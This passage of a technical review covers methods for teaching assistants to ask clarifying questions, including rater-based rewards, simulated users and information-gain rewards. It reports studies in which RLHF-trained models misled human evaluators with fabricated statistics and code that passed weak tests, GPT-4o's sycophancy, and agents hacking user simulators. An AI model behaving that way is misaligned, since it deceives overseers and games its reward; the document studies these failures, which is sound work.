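Instructions for editing a picture get 8 out of 10 from the first group and 3 from the second, for an average of 6. Asking users which they mean gets 5 from everyone, because it hasn't solved their problem yet. Once the user answers, the assistant can give the right instructions, which are worth 8, minus 1 for the extra exchange. Starting with a question therefore makes the whole conversation worth 7, compared with 6 for starting with a guess, but the guess scores higher, 6 to 5, when only the first reply is rated.

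Training enlarges that difference. If the original model asked the question 20% of the time, the best policy under a KL penalty with β = 0.5 would ask it about 3% of the time.

A paid rater may favor the guess even more, because the rater isn't trying to remove a heart and infers from the reply what the request meant. If the instructions look competent, the rater may assume the interpretation is correct and give the reply an 8 without thinking of the other reading.

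Unlike follow-up questions, acknowledgements have an advantage in these ratings, because a phrase like "I understand" takes almost no time to read and sounds attentive whether or not the rest of the reply shows any understanding. This may be why Mistral's acknowledgements increased while its follow-up questions fell, although Shaikh and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

### Convincing raters who could check

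A rater can also approve a wrong answer to a clear question. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared models before and after reward training on two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, Llama-2-7B was given a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question, and wrote an argument for its choice. In the second, Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote a program to solve a problem.

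The researchers used three rewards. For the reading questions, one reward model learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and another learned from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two replies to their own prompts. There weren't enough human ratings of programs to train on, so they imitated how people check code. Their raters typically wrote two or three simple tests, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests available. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between different people's verdicts.

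After training, 35 experienced readers judged the answers and 10 students judged the programs. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, were paid more for correct judgments, and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

| Reward used in training | Change in approval (points) | Raters' errors | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
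| Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two simple program tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely changed. In the first row, where the raters had only two answers to choose from, they ended up doing worse than chance.

The evaluators tried as hard after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions in both cases, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. But the errors were harder to find. The trained Llama made up statistics or picked out fragments of the passage that supported its answer, and its arguments no longer contradicted themselves. Its programs were less readable, so the students relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed all the student's tests but only 27%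 of the full set, while the earlier model's program failed the student's first test but passed 58% of the full set.

This can happen without any intention to mislead. If a convincing error earns the same reward as a correct answer, training makes both more likely, and convincing errors were apparently easier for these models to learn. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved at the task and misled people far less often.

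The models were small, and three minutes is short for a passage of that length, so the raters would presumably have caught more with more time. But the judgments behind the first reward had no time limit, so hurried ratings during training can't fully explain the result. These raters also had an advantage over raters of ordinary conversation, because they knew the exact question and had the passage in front of them.

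### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Having users rate replies to their own prompts removes one of these problems, since users know what they meant. OpenAI tried this with an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. It finished rolling out the update on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, a tendency known as sycophancy. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

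According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, and the update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI also says that user feedback can favor agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift.

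That was an early assessment, and OpenAI hasn't shown results for the same update without the thumbs data, so it's unclear how much the buttons contributed. But the explanation is plausible, because users typically click soon after reading a reply, long before they can know whether advice to quit a job, for example, was good. An earlier, shorter account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

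The tests before release had much the same weakness. OpenAI gave the new version to a small group of users and compared it with the old one on measures that included thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates. A model trained to earn approval would do well on those. The automated test results were good too, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

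OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, and then fully restored the previous version of the model. It promised to add sycophancy tests, to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user tests look good, and to give more weight to testers who talk with the model. It also planned to weight long-term satisfaction more heavily when using feedback, but neither account explains how it would measure that satisfaction.

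### Written standards for graders

Developers can give graders written instructions instead of relying on their first impressions. The instructions can tell graders to reward replies that serve what the user meant and to mark down guesses where the assistant should have asked. Some published standards already include related guidance. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) told the assistant to consider which actions are "sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals" and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a revision of 18 August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises.

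Less is public about how the document affects training. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company trains models towards the Spec and tests them against it, but that the Spec describes desired behaviour, not training methods. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI lists consistency with the Spec among the things it considers when choosing rewards, along with correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. It doesn't give graders' instructions or say how it weights these factors.

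The weights matter because the Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the April 2025 update went out. A standard has little effect if another part of the reward gives more credit for breaking it. OpenAI acknowledges that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the Spec. It has since published test scenarios that cover as much of the document as possible, and reports that newer models comply better.

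Written standards could plausibly correct the bias against questions. Ellinger and Groh changed how a model handles ambiguity by using preferences chosen for that purpose. Developers may have made a similar change to GPT-5 and its contemporaries, which would explain their higher scores in *HumanAgencyBench*, but the scores alone can't show why those models ask more questions.

But a grader can't learn from instructions what a particular user had in mind. As OpenAI notes, the assistant rarely knows a user's full situation or intent, and a grader who sees only the same prompt knows no more. The grader can recognise that "I need to remove a heart" is ambiguous and reward a clarifying question. If the assistant guesses instead, the grader usually can't tell whether it guessed right until the user replies, so a reward for guessing correctly has to be based on later turns.

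## Simulated conversations: scoring a reply by what follows it

The user's next message usually shows whether a guess was right or a clarifying question was worth asking, so developers can delay the score until later in the conversation. Real people can't continue thousands of half-finished conversations during training, so developers normally use a user simulator, a language model that plays the user. The reward then depends on how closely the simulator behaves like a person.

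### Waiting for one more exchange

*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) describes a way to collect preferences based on where each reply leads. Its example is the question "How long does a football match last?", whose answer is 90 minutes or 60, depending on which game the speaker means. With ordinary single-turn labels, annotators tend to prefer a complete answer over a question about which game, even if the answer assumes the wrong one. With double-turn preferences, annotators first answer the clarifying question and read the model's next reply, then prefer whichever opening reply led to the answer they expected.

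The method combines the preferences of several people, because a question helps only if they mean different things. Each opening reply scores the share of users who end up with the right answer:

score = (1/k) · Σ match(final answer to user i, answer user i expected)

Suppose five people ask how long a football match lasts, and three mean soccer while two mean American football. The reply "90 minutes" scores 3/5. Asking "Soccer or American football?" scores 5/5 if the model then answers everyone correctly, but only 3/5 if it doesn't know the length of an American football game. If all five had meant soccer, both replies would have scored 5/5. Zhang and colleagues break ties in favor of the direct answer, so the model gets credit for asking only when people mean different things and their clarifications help it answer more of them correctly.

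No live annotators took part in the experiment. The researchers took search queries for which people had already marked several correct answers, treated each answer as a separate user, and had a model write that user's reply. They then trained three small models with DPO. The scores are F1, which here measures how well the final answers matched the expected ones:

| Behaviour and training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
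|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, supervised | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, single-turn reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, double-turn preferences | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Asks or answers, supervised | 21.3 | 28.2 | 20.3 |
| Asks or answers, double-turn preferences | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Double-turn preferences beat the single-turn reward model by four to six points. Both ranked the same candidate questions, so this shows that looking ahead selects better questions. Both models always ask, so the comparison can't show whether single-turn labels make a model guess instead. Testing that would require training the model in the last row with single-turn labels as well.

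That model was also poor at deciding when to ask. The Llama 2 version asked about 56% of the time, and its choices matched human labels of which queries were ambiguous in 53.7% of cases, compared with 52.1% for asking at random at the same rate. It did better at answering directly when the query was clear and it had the right answer (61.9%, compared with 55.4% at random).

The simulated users may also have been too helpful. On queries with only one correct answer, the Llama 2 model that always asked a clarifying question scored 38.3 after double-turn training, while the model that always answered directly scored 25.4. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help a model answer correctly even when the query is unambiguous. But the simulated user knew the expected answer and could hint at it, even though the researchers discarded replies that stated it outright. A real user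 who doesn't know the answer can't give such hints, though they can still clarify what they meant, such as which kind of football.

### CollabLLM: an average over possible futures

A single extra exchange is too short for a task like writing an article, where a bad assumption may only come to light several drafts later. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score each reply by simulating the conversation further. Let h be the conversation so far, m the assistant's reply and g the user's hidden goal. The multiturn-aware reward is an expectation, the average over possible continuations f:

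MR(m | h, g) = E_f [ R*(h, m, f | g) ]

R* scores the whole conversation, including the part before the reply:

R* = task score − min(λ · tokens, 1) + interactivity

The task score compares the final document, program or answer with a reference solution. The middle term is a penalty that grows with the number of tokens the user has to read and write, up to a maximum of 1. Interactivity is a score between 0 and 1 that a language model gives for how well the assistant engages the user.

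GPT-4o-mini generates the continuations by playing a user who knows the goal and tries to reach it, with instructions to keep the style of the user's earlier messages. Simulating every conversation to its end would take too much computation, so a window w limits how many further turns the simulator plays. At w = 0, the reward scores the conversation immediately after the reply. Wu and colleagues recommend w = 2 as a compromise between quality and computation.

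For an example with invented scores, suppose a user wants help with a toast for her brother's wedding. She wants it to last two minutes and contain no jokes, but hasn't said so. The assistant could write a draft at once, or first ask how long and how funny the toast should be. The token penalty is 0.05 per 100 tokens, and the simulator plays two futures for each reply:

| Reply and what follows | Task score | Tokens | Penalty | Interactivity | Total |
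|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft; she asks for changes | 0.5 | 1,200 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Draft; she gives up | 0.3 | 800 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Question; she answers it | 0.8 | 600 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Question; she isn't sure | 0.4 | 800 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The draft averages 0.3 and the question 1.05, so training would favor the question.

Part of that lead comes from the interactivity score rather than from looking ahead. Suppose each reply were scored immediately, when the draft has a task score of 0.4 and a penalty of 0.25, and the question has a task score of 0 and a penalty of 0.02. Without interactivity, the draft would win by 0.15 to −0.02. Scoring the simulated futures reverses this, to −0.1 for the draft and 0.25 for the question. But with interactivity included, the question wins by 0.78 to 0.55 even when scored immediately. Because the terms are added together, a question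 that gains 0.4 in interactivity can lose up to 0.4 in task score without lowering its total.

In a similar case from Wu and colleagues, a user wanted a Python function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model wrote one that also removed common words, which the user hadn't asked for, while CollabLLM asked about such details first. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code. The three-part reward was slightly higher for the question at w = 0 and much higher at w = 2 and w = 3, because the user's answers led to a correct program.

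The best evidence for looking ahead is a comparison on the document task. Rewards with windows of one to three turns generally produced better documents and shorter conversations than the same three-part reward at w = 0. Every version included interactivity in the reward, so its inclusion can't explain the difference.

### What the training changed

Wu and colleagues trained four versions of Llama-3.1-8B. They trained the supervised version to imitate the replies with the highest rewards in simulated conversations, and the offline DPO version on pairs of better and worse replies from such conversations. They then trained the supervised version further with PPO and the offline DPO version further with online DPO, both with new simulations of the model's own replies.

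The table gives results with simulated users. Where a cell has three numbers, they are for documents, code and maths in that order.

| Version | Documents (BLEU) | Code (% passed) | Maths (% correct) | Tokens (thousands) | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 | 2.49 / 1.59 / 3.40 | 46 / 22 / 44 |
| Untrained, told to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 2.18 / 1.51 / 2.90 | 62 / 34 / 46 |
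| Supervised | 35.2 | 11.7 | 13.5 | 2.21 / 1.35 / 2.88 | 68 / 42 / 58 |
| PPO | 38.5 | 14.0 | 13.0 | 2.00 / 1.35 / 2.59 | 78 / 41 / 52 |
| Offline DPO | 36.4 | 12.3 | 15.5 | 2.15 / 1.35 / 2.40 | 82 / 47 / 50 |
| Online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 2.00 / 1.31 / 2.37 | 92 / 52 / 60 |

The paper's headline 18.5% improvement in task performance is a relative gain over the model instructed to ask questions. In absolute terms, online DPO gained 1.8 BLEU points on documents, 2 percentage points on code and 4 on maths.

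Interactivity rose far more, by a relative 46.3%, but this is weaker evidence of better conversations because both training and evaluation relied on a model judge's ratings of interactivity. The same model, GPT-4o-mini, also simulated the user in both training and testing. The fall in tokens is more reassuring, because it means the assistant didn't become more interactive just by writing more.

The version trained on code also asked for clarification more often on a different task, a test that mixes ambiguous and clear questions. It did so on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training. But it directly answered only 72% of the clear ones, down from 90%.

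Wu and colleagues then tested CollabLLM with 201 people, who wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Each person worked with one of three unidentified assistants for at least eight turns. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4% relative to the untrained model. About 57% of its users rated their document at least 9 out of 10, compared with 39% of the untrained model's users.

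The study also suggests that the training taught the model more than a general tendency to ask questions. People spent 15.6% less time with CollabLLM than with the model instructed to ask questions, which one participant said "asked me the same questions over and over." One CollabLLM user also had to repeat information. Participants rated their own documents, so the results show that they were more satisfied, but not whether other readers would have found the writing better.

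### Users who don't yet know what they want

CollabLLM's simulated user starts with a complete goal, so the model only needs to ask about it, but real users may not have one yet. For example, someone who asks for a personal essay with "a unique tone" might discover which tone they want only after seeing one draft that is too emotional and another that is too distant.

*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) simulates such users by arranging their wishes in a tree, with more specific wishes below general ones. A user may begin by wanting a poem that includes an animal. The next wish down is for a pet, and the wishes below that are for a cat and an indoor setting. The user can't mention a wish before discovering it, so "What kind of pet?" gets only a vague answer. A poem about a cat, or a suggestion of one, makes the user realise that they want a cat. A related suggestion that misses,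 such as a dog, can also bring the user closer to discovering the wish.

Each reply then earns

R = newly discovered wishes − min(λ · excess tokens, 1)

where excess tokens are those above a set length. Since each discovery earns 1 and the penalty never exceeds 1, a very long list of options at least breaks even if one of them is right.

In simulated creative writing, Qwen3-8B with instructions to help users explore scored 39.0 for discovery on a scale from 0 to 100, and the best trained version scored 45.2 with about a third fewer tokens. With Llama-3.1-8B, the training improved creative writing but not technical writing. CollabLLM did slightly worse than the untrained Llama on all three tasks, which Kim and colleagues attribute to clarifying questions that the simulated users couldn't answer. An assistant's ranking therefore depends partly on assumptions about what users know, although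 they report that their models also did at least as well as the others with CollabLLM's simulator.

Their results also give a reason to distrust judged interactivity. In creative writing, supervised training raised Qwen's interactivity score from 36.2 to 90.4, while its discovery score fell from 35.2 to 34.9. The supervised model kept offering options and questions but seldom settled on one to develop. Adding DPO after supervised training lowered interactivity to 72.1 and raised discovery to 44.0.

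Kim and colleagues also had 75 people write a story, poem or essay with one of three assistants. Of those who used DiscoverLLM, 84% rated the interaction 8 or higher out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained model and 72% for the one instructed to explore. If the groups were equal in size, the difference between 84% and 80% is one person. Some participants said the assistant had anticipated what they wanted, while others found its options overwhelming.

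Another limitation is that the tree fixes in advance what the user will turn out to want, so a simulated user can't adopt a wish merely because the assistant proposed it. When a real person accepts a proposal, it would be hard to tell from the conversation alone whether they adopted the wish in this way or discovered that they already had it.

### Does training against a simulator help real people?

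CollabLLM and DiscoverLLM each used one kind of simulator for training, so neither study shows how much the choice of simulator matters. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of the same assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, changing only the simulator.

The simplest simulator was a language model instructed to role-play a user. A second version opened with a real user's first message, and a third had a persona, such as an impatient user. The last was the same language model, fine-tuned on the users' side of the WildChat conversations. The reward was always the average score from two model judges, which were given the whole conversation and the user's intent.

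In the human test, 283 people wrote the same three kinds of text as in CollabLLM's study. For at least five turns, they compared replies from two assistants side by side, picked the better one and continued from it. The researchers also used WildBench, in which a model writes the next reply in a real conversation and judges assess it against a checklist. The last two columns of the table give the judges' scores, out of 100, when each assistant talked to the simplest role-player or to the fitted simulator.

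| Simulator used in training | Wins over untrained, people | Wins over untrained, WildBench | Score with role-player | Score with fitted simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| Role-player | 50.6% | 55.4% | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| Role-player, real first message | – | 59.9% | 87.6 | 78.2 |
| Role-player, personas | – | 61.3% | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| Fitted to real users | 58.1% | 68.4% | 88.7 | 82.5 |

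Training with the simple role-player raised the assistant's score with that role-player by 20 points, yet people preferred it to the untrained assistant only 50.6% of the time, which is about chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the fitted simulator to the untrained one 58.1% of the time, and to the one trained with the role-player 57.3% of the time. Testing only with the role-player would not have revealed this difference, because the two trained assistants scored 88.5 and 88.7 on that test.

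Using a larger model for the role-player did not significantly improve WildBench results. A larger fitted simulator did help, and the assistant trained with the largest one beat the untrained assistant 75% of the time. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger model writes more fluent messages without making them more typical of real users.

The 50.6% does not necessarily contradict CollabLLM, which people liked better after training with a role-playing simulator. The writing tasks were the same, but almost everything else differed. CollabLLM started from a larger model and trained on tasks with reference solutions, so much of its reward came from whether the final document or program was right. This may have limited the damage from an unrealistic simulated user. Its reward also penalized token use. Suh and colleagues' assistants learned from open-ended chat, and their reward depended entirely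 on the judges' opinions.

The human measures may matter just as much. CollabLLM's participants rated a conversation after experiencing its results, and the researchers timed them, whereas Suh and colleagues' participants chose between two replies before seeing where either would lead. Participants making that choice may prefer a finished draft to a clarifying question, even if the question would have saved work later, so this measure could underestimate an assistant that had learned to ask.

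The results are compatible if a role-playing simulator can be good enough for some rewards and tasks but not others. Suh and colleagues show that success with such a simulator doesn't guarantee any benefit to people, but not that CollabLLM's benefit was illusory. CollabLLM might have done even better with a fitted simulator. Testing that would require training it with each kind of simulator and running the same human study on both versions.

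### Exploiting a predictable user

An agent can exploit its simulated user even when its reward is based on an objective check of the result. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to handle requests such as travel bookings. They based the reward on whether the final database matched the correct one, so a polite but useless conversation received no reward.

The researchers trained one agent with a predictable simulator and another with a more varied one. Both simulators were the language model DeepSeek-V3.2, with the temperature, which controls the randomness of its wording, set to 0.1 for the predictable simulator and 1.0 for the varied one. The agent with the predictable simulator earned higher rewards and learned faster.

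Zeng and colleagues then tested both agents with GPT-4.1 as the user. On retail tasks, the first agent improved until about step 600 or 700 and then declined sharply. It did not decline this way with DeepSeek, the training simulator, so a developer who tested only with DeepSeek would have missed the problem. The agent trained with the varied simulator stayed stable or kept improving with GPT-4.1, and eventually overtook the first.

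The researchers call this user-simulator hacking. They suggest that an agent can learn phrasings that prompt a particular simulator to give extra hints or favorable replies. The database check would still count the task as done, even if the agent relied on help that another user wouldn't give. The test curves fit this explanation, but they don't show which phrasings the agent used, and both test users were models. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns of another exploitable flaw, that some simulators agree with the assistant's errors, and proposes training the simulator to be more realistic before relying on its reactions.

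### More realistic simulated users

Prompted models tend to write like assistants even when they are playing users. In *AutoSim* (2026), a model playing a search-system user wrote 37.5 words per message, while real users wrote 12.8. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) replaced the simulator in τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, with 451 people. On an index of how closely users' behaviour and feedback resemble those of real people, the best of 31 simulators scored 76.0 and people scored 92.7. The benchmark's success reward was also largely unrelated to how people judged the service's quality.

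Fine-tuning on real messages makes a simulator sound more human but can make it stray from the user's task. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) counted a simulated conversation as valid if it conveyed at least 80% of the user's task, ended properly, avoided basic errors and passed as human with at least one of three detectors. Suh and colleagues' fitted simulator produced valid conversations 14.1% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted to play a user, did so 6.7% of the time, mostly because it sounded unnatural. Of the conversations with real users, 80.2% were valid.

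Gul and colleagues trained their own simulator, UserLM-2.0, with rewards for both conveying the task and sounding natural, and it reached 46.2%. For naturalness, they trained a small model to tell simulated users from real ones, and rewarded the simulator when this detector classified it as real. When the detector stayed fixed, the simulator learned within 75 steps to fool it by writing longer messages over fewer turns. The final detectors scored it as less natural than a simulator trained without any naturalness reward. Retraining the detector every 25 steps largely solved this problem. However, even UserLM-2.0 reached only 12.6% on the most complex tasks.

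By this measure, Suh and colleagues' simulator conveyed only about 61% of its task on average, yet people preferred the assistant trained with it. A simulator that leaves things out would be poor for testing an assistant, because the assistant might be blamed for the simulator's omissions. It may still be useful for training, since real users are vague too. Gul and colleagues didn't train an assistant with UserLM-2.0, so it's unclear whether its greater accuracy would help in training.

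Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, also rewarded a simulator for passing as human. Their judge compares the simulator's message with the real user's and rates from 1 to 7 which is more likely to be genuine. The reward stops rising at 5 because, in early experiments, simulators learned to seem more human to the judge than the real users did. The cap may not have fully prevented this. A perfect imitation would be mistaken for the real user 50% of the time, but people chose the simulator's message 57% of the time in chats and exactly 50% in Reddit discussions.

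A simulated user could also provide the reward itself. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained simulators on WildChat to write a private reaction to each reply, including a rating from 1 to 5, before writing the next message. Real users don't record such thoughts, so Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred them from the conversations. In a separate set of conversations that people had rated, the 12-billion-parameter simulator's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.40, compared with 0.30 for a prompted model of the same size.

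Naous and colleagues then trained an assistant on a smaller simulator's ratings. This took less than half the computation of training with a separate judge, and it raised the share of WildBench checklist items the assistant satisfied from 28.8% to 41.4%. But an assistant trained with a prompted simulator and a separate judge reached 39.8%, and replacing that simulator with one fitted to real users, with the same judge, added only 0.8 points. On the same measure, Suh and colleagues' fitted simulator had an advantage of about five points over the role-player that opened with a real user's first message. The advantage of a fitted simulator therefore seems to vary with the training setup, and Naous and colleagues did not test whether people would notice the difference.

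## Clarifying questions: scoring a question by what its answer adds

Developers can make credit assignment easier by scoring each question separately, according to how much the user's reply helps a model predict the right answer. This process reward requires training requests with known answers, but no human ratings of the questions.

### A reward in three parts

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, describe a method of this kind called CIGAsk. In one example, a user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward amount" without giving a year, and the table lists figures for both 2018 and 2019. One model, which was prompted to clarify, asked, "Could you provide more context?" When the user repeated the request, the model gave a wrong figure. The trained model asked which period the user meant and answered correctly after the user said 2019.

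During training, GPT-4o plays a user and knows what that user meant. The agent can ask up to three questions before it answers. The outcome score measures how many words the final answer shares with the correct one, from 0 to 1. Each question also earns a reward based on its information gain:

gain = log P₀(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P₀(correct answer | same conversation without the reply)

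P₀ is the probability under a frozen reference model. Suppose this model gives the correct figure a probability of 0.3 without the reply and 0.9 with it. The gain is log 3, or about 1.1. Li and colleagues multiply gains by 0.3, so the question earns about 0.33. If the reply to a vague question leaves the probability at 0.3, that question earns nothing. Both versions of the conversation include the question, so the agent gets credit only for what the user's reply adds.

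The last part is a bonus that depends on whether the dataset labels the request as ambiguous:

| | Agent asked | Agent didn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

The bonus is needed because training compares each question's gain with the average gain for questions asked in other attempts at the same request. This teaches the agent which questions work better, but it can't teach it to prefer asking to answering.

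The scorer stays frozen so that the reward for a given question doesn't change as the agent learns. When Li and colleagues used the agent's current version as the scorer, the agent's answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.607, and the share of ambiguous requests it asked about fell from 87% to 23%. Like the frozen listeners in the picture games, a frozen scorer can still have blind spots, but they don't change during training.

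### What each part contributed

The main test, PACIFIC, has 1,952 requests about financial tables and text. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Version | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to answer directly | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Prompted to ask every time | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompted to choose | 0.481 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| Supervised training only | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
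| Outcome score only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Outcome and gain | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Outcome and bonus | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| All three | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

With the outcome score alone, the model rarely learned to ask, even though asking would have improved many answers. The bonus made the largest difference to how often it asked, but it also improved the questions. Without the bonus, about twice as many questions failed, usually because the model wrote the user's reply itself or restated the request without asking anything.

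The full version still asks too often. Only about 16% of PACIFIC's requests are ambiguous, and the full version asks about 26% of the clear ones, so roughly six in ten of its questions were unnecessary. This seems to depend on the model, because Gemma-2-9B, trained the same way, asked about 81.3% of ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of clear ones.

Li and colleagues trained each version only once, which makes the smaller differences hard to interpret. Changing the bonus from 0.3 to either 0.1 or 0.5 lowered the answer score to about 0.70, below the 0.736 scored with no bonus. It's hard to see why a small bonus would do worse than both a medium one and none, so scores probably vary by several points between training runs. The five-point gain from adding the information term could be partly luck, but the rise in asking from 17% to 87% is far too large for that.

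The gain also depends on the simulated user replying sensibly. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a 7-billion-parameter model as the simulated user, the answer score barely changed (0.783), but with a 3-billion-parameter model it fell to 0.677. In eight conversations checked by hand, the smaller model's reply matched the user's intent only once. For example, when asked which expense it meant, it named research and development instead of sales and administration. A good question can lose its reward because of a wrong reply like this. No real users took part in the tests.

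### The simulator that answered everything

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of another agent. The agent handles customer requests in τ-bench. After each of its actions, the small model, called the clarifier, either asks the user a question or does nothing. The reward compares how well a model can predict a written description of the user's goal, G, with and without the question Q and the reply A:

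R = log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)

Here x is the conversation so far. Deng and colleagues divide both terms by the length of G so that longer goals don't produce larger rewards. If the clarifier doesn't ask a question, the two terms are equal and the reward is zero. A question that only adds clutter can make the goal harder to predict, which makes the reward negative.

The reward is known as pointwise mutual information. By Bayes' rule, and assuming that the question alone reveals nothing about the goal,

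P(G | x, Q, A) = P(G | x) · P(A | G, Q, x) / P(A | Q, x)

Taking logarithms and subtracting log P(G | x) leaves

R = log [P(A | G, Q, x) / P(A | Q, x)]

A reply therefore scores higher if a user with this goal is likely to give it and users in general are not. In one example, a customer wants to exchange sneakers and pay any difference with a gift card. Asking her to confirm the exchange scored −0.05 because she only repeated what she had said, while asking how she wanted to pay scored 0.65 because she gave the card's number.

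In early experiments, the clarifier learned to repeatedly ask questions like "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" The cooperative simulated user answered each one by revealing the next part of its goal, so these questions earned high rewards. The strategy failed in more complex situations that needed specific questions. This is another case of user-simulator hacking. The reward correctly measured how informative the replies were, but the simulated user gave the same help whether or not the clarifier had worked out what was missing.

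Deng and colleagues fixed this by training with a stricter simulator, which answers vague questions with "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked," and testing with the original one. CIGAsk's simulator has similar instructions to push back on vague questions. Real people presumably fall between the strict and original simulators, since many would answer the question "Anything else?" if they had forgotten something.

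The table shows how often an agent based on Qwen3-8B completed its tasks. Training used only retail tasks.

| Clarifier | Retail | Airline | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 14.3% | 0 |
| Untrained | 16.5% | 13.3% | 4.2 |
| Trained on a judge's ratings of questions | 18.3% | 8.0% | 2.9 |
| Trained on log P(G \| x, Q, A) only | 15.6% | 10.0% | 2.4 |
| Trained on information gain | 18.3% | 17.3% | 1.3 |

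Across five agents, the trained clarifier raised average success from 23.6% to 27.3% with about one question per task. These gains are small, and with only 50 airline tasks, each task counts for two percentage points. But clarification could add little for the Qwen agent, which completed only 18% of tasks even when the user explained everything at the start.

The five-point fall in the fourth row is puzzling. All the questions tried at one point in a conversation share the same starting value, log P(G | x), so it cancels out when the algorithm compares each question's score with the average. Dropping it can change only how asking compares with staying silent. The fall must come from that change or from chance differences between training runs.

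Unlike CIGAsk, this method uses the model in training as its own scorer, and the reward still rose steadily. So a changing scorer doesn't always cause the collapse that Li and colleagues saw. A possible weakness of the method is that a question containing a good guess about the goal could earn some reward before the user says anything, because the comparison removes both the question and the reply.

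### Rewarding the wording of a question

A designer can avoid estimating probabilities by rewarding features that good questions tend to have. *Clarify or Answer* (Cao, Wen and Wang, 2026) does this for questions about pictures. In one example, a user shows a picture of a hand gesture and asks whether it is appropriate for ordering two bottles of milk, and the answer depends on the country.

The relevance reward depends on two checks of a question's wording. The first is for keywords linked to the type of missing context, such as "country", "law" and "custom" for cultural background. The second is for phrasing typical of specific questions, such as "which kind" or a choice between two options. A question earns 0.3 for passing both checks and 0.1 for passing one, and loses 0.1 for passing neither.

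Questions that this reward misjudges are easy to invent. For example, "Is the milk from this country or another one?" passes both checks but doesn't help, while "Are you in Greece?" fails both even though the answer could settle the matter.

Cao and colleagues combine this reward with four others. One gives 0.5 if the user's reply changes the final answer and −0.3 if it doesn't. The rest reward correct format, difference from the original question, and similarity to a question that people had checked. They then removed some of these rewards and measured the effectiveness of the resulting questions, which depends on whether the reply changes the answer:

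| Rewards used | Effectiveness |
|---|---|
| All five | 0.248 |
| Without the keyword reward | 0.126 |
| Without the reward for differing from the original question | 0.107 |
| Without the reward for changing the answer | 0.145 |
| Format and similarity to the checked question only | 0.101 |

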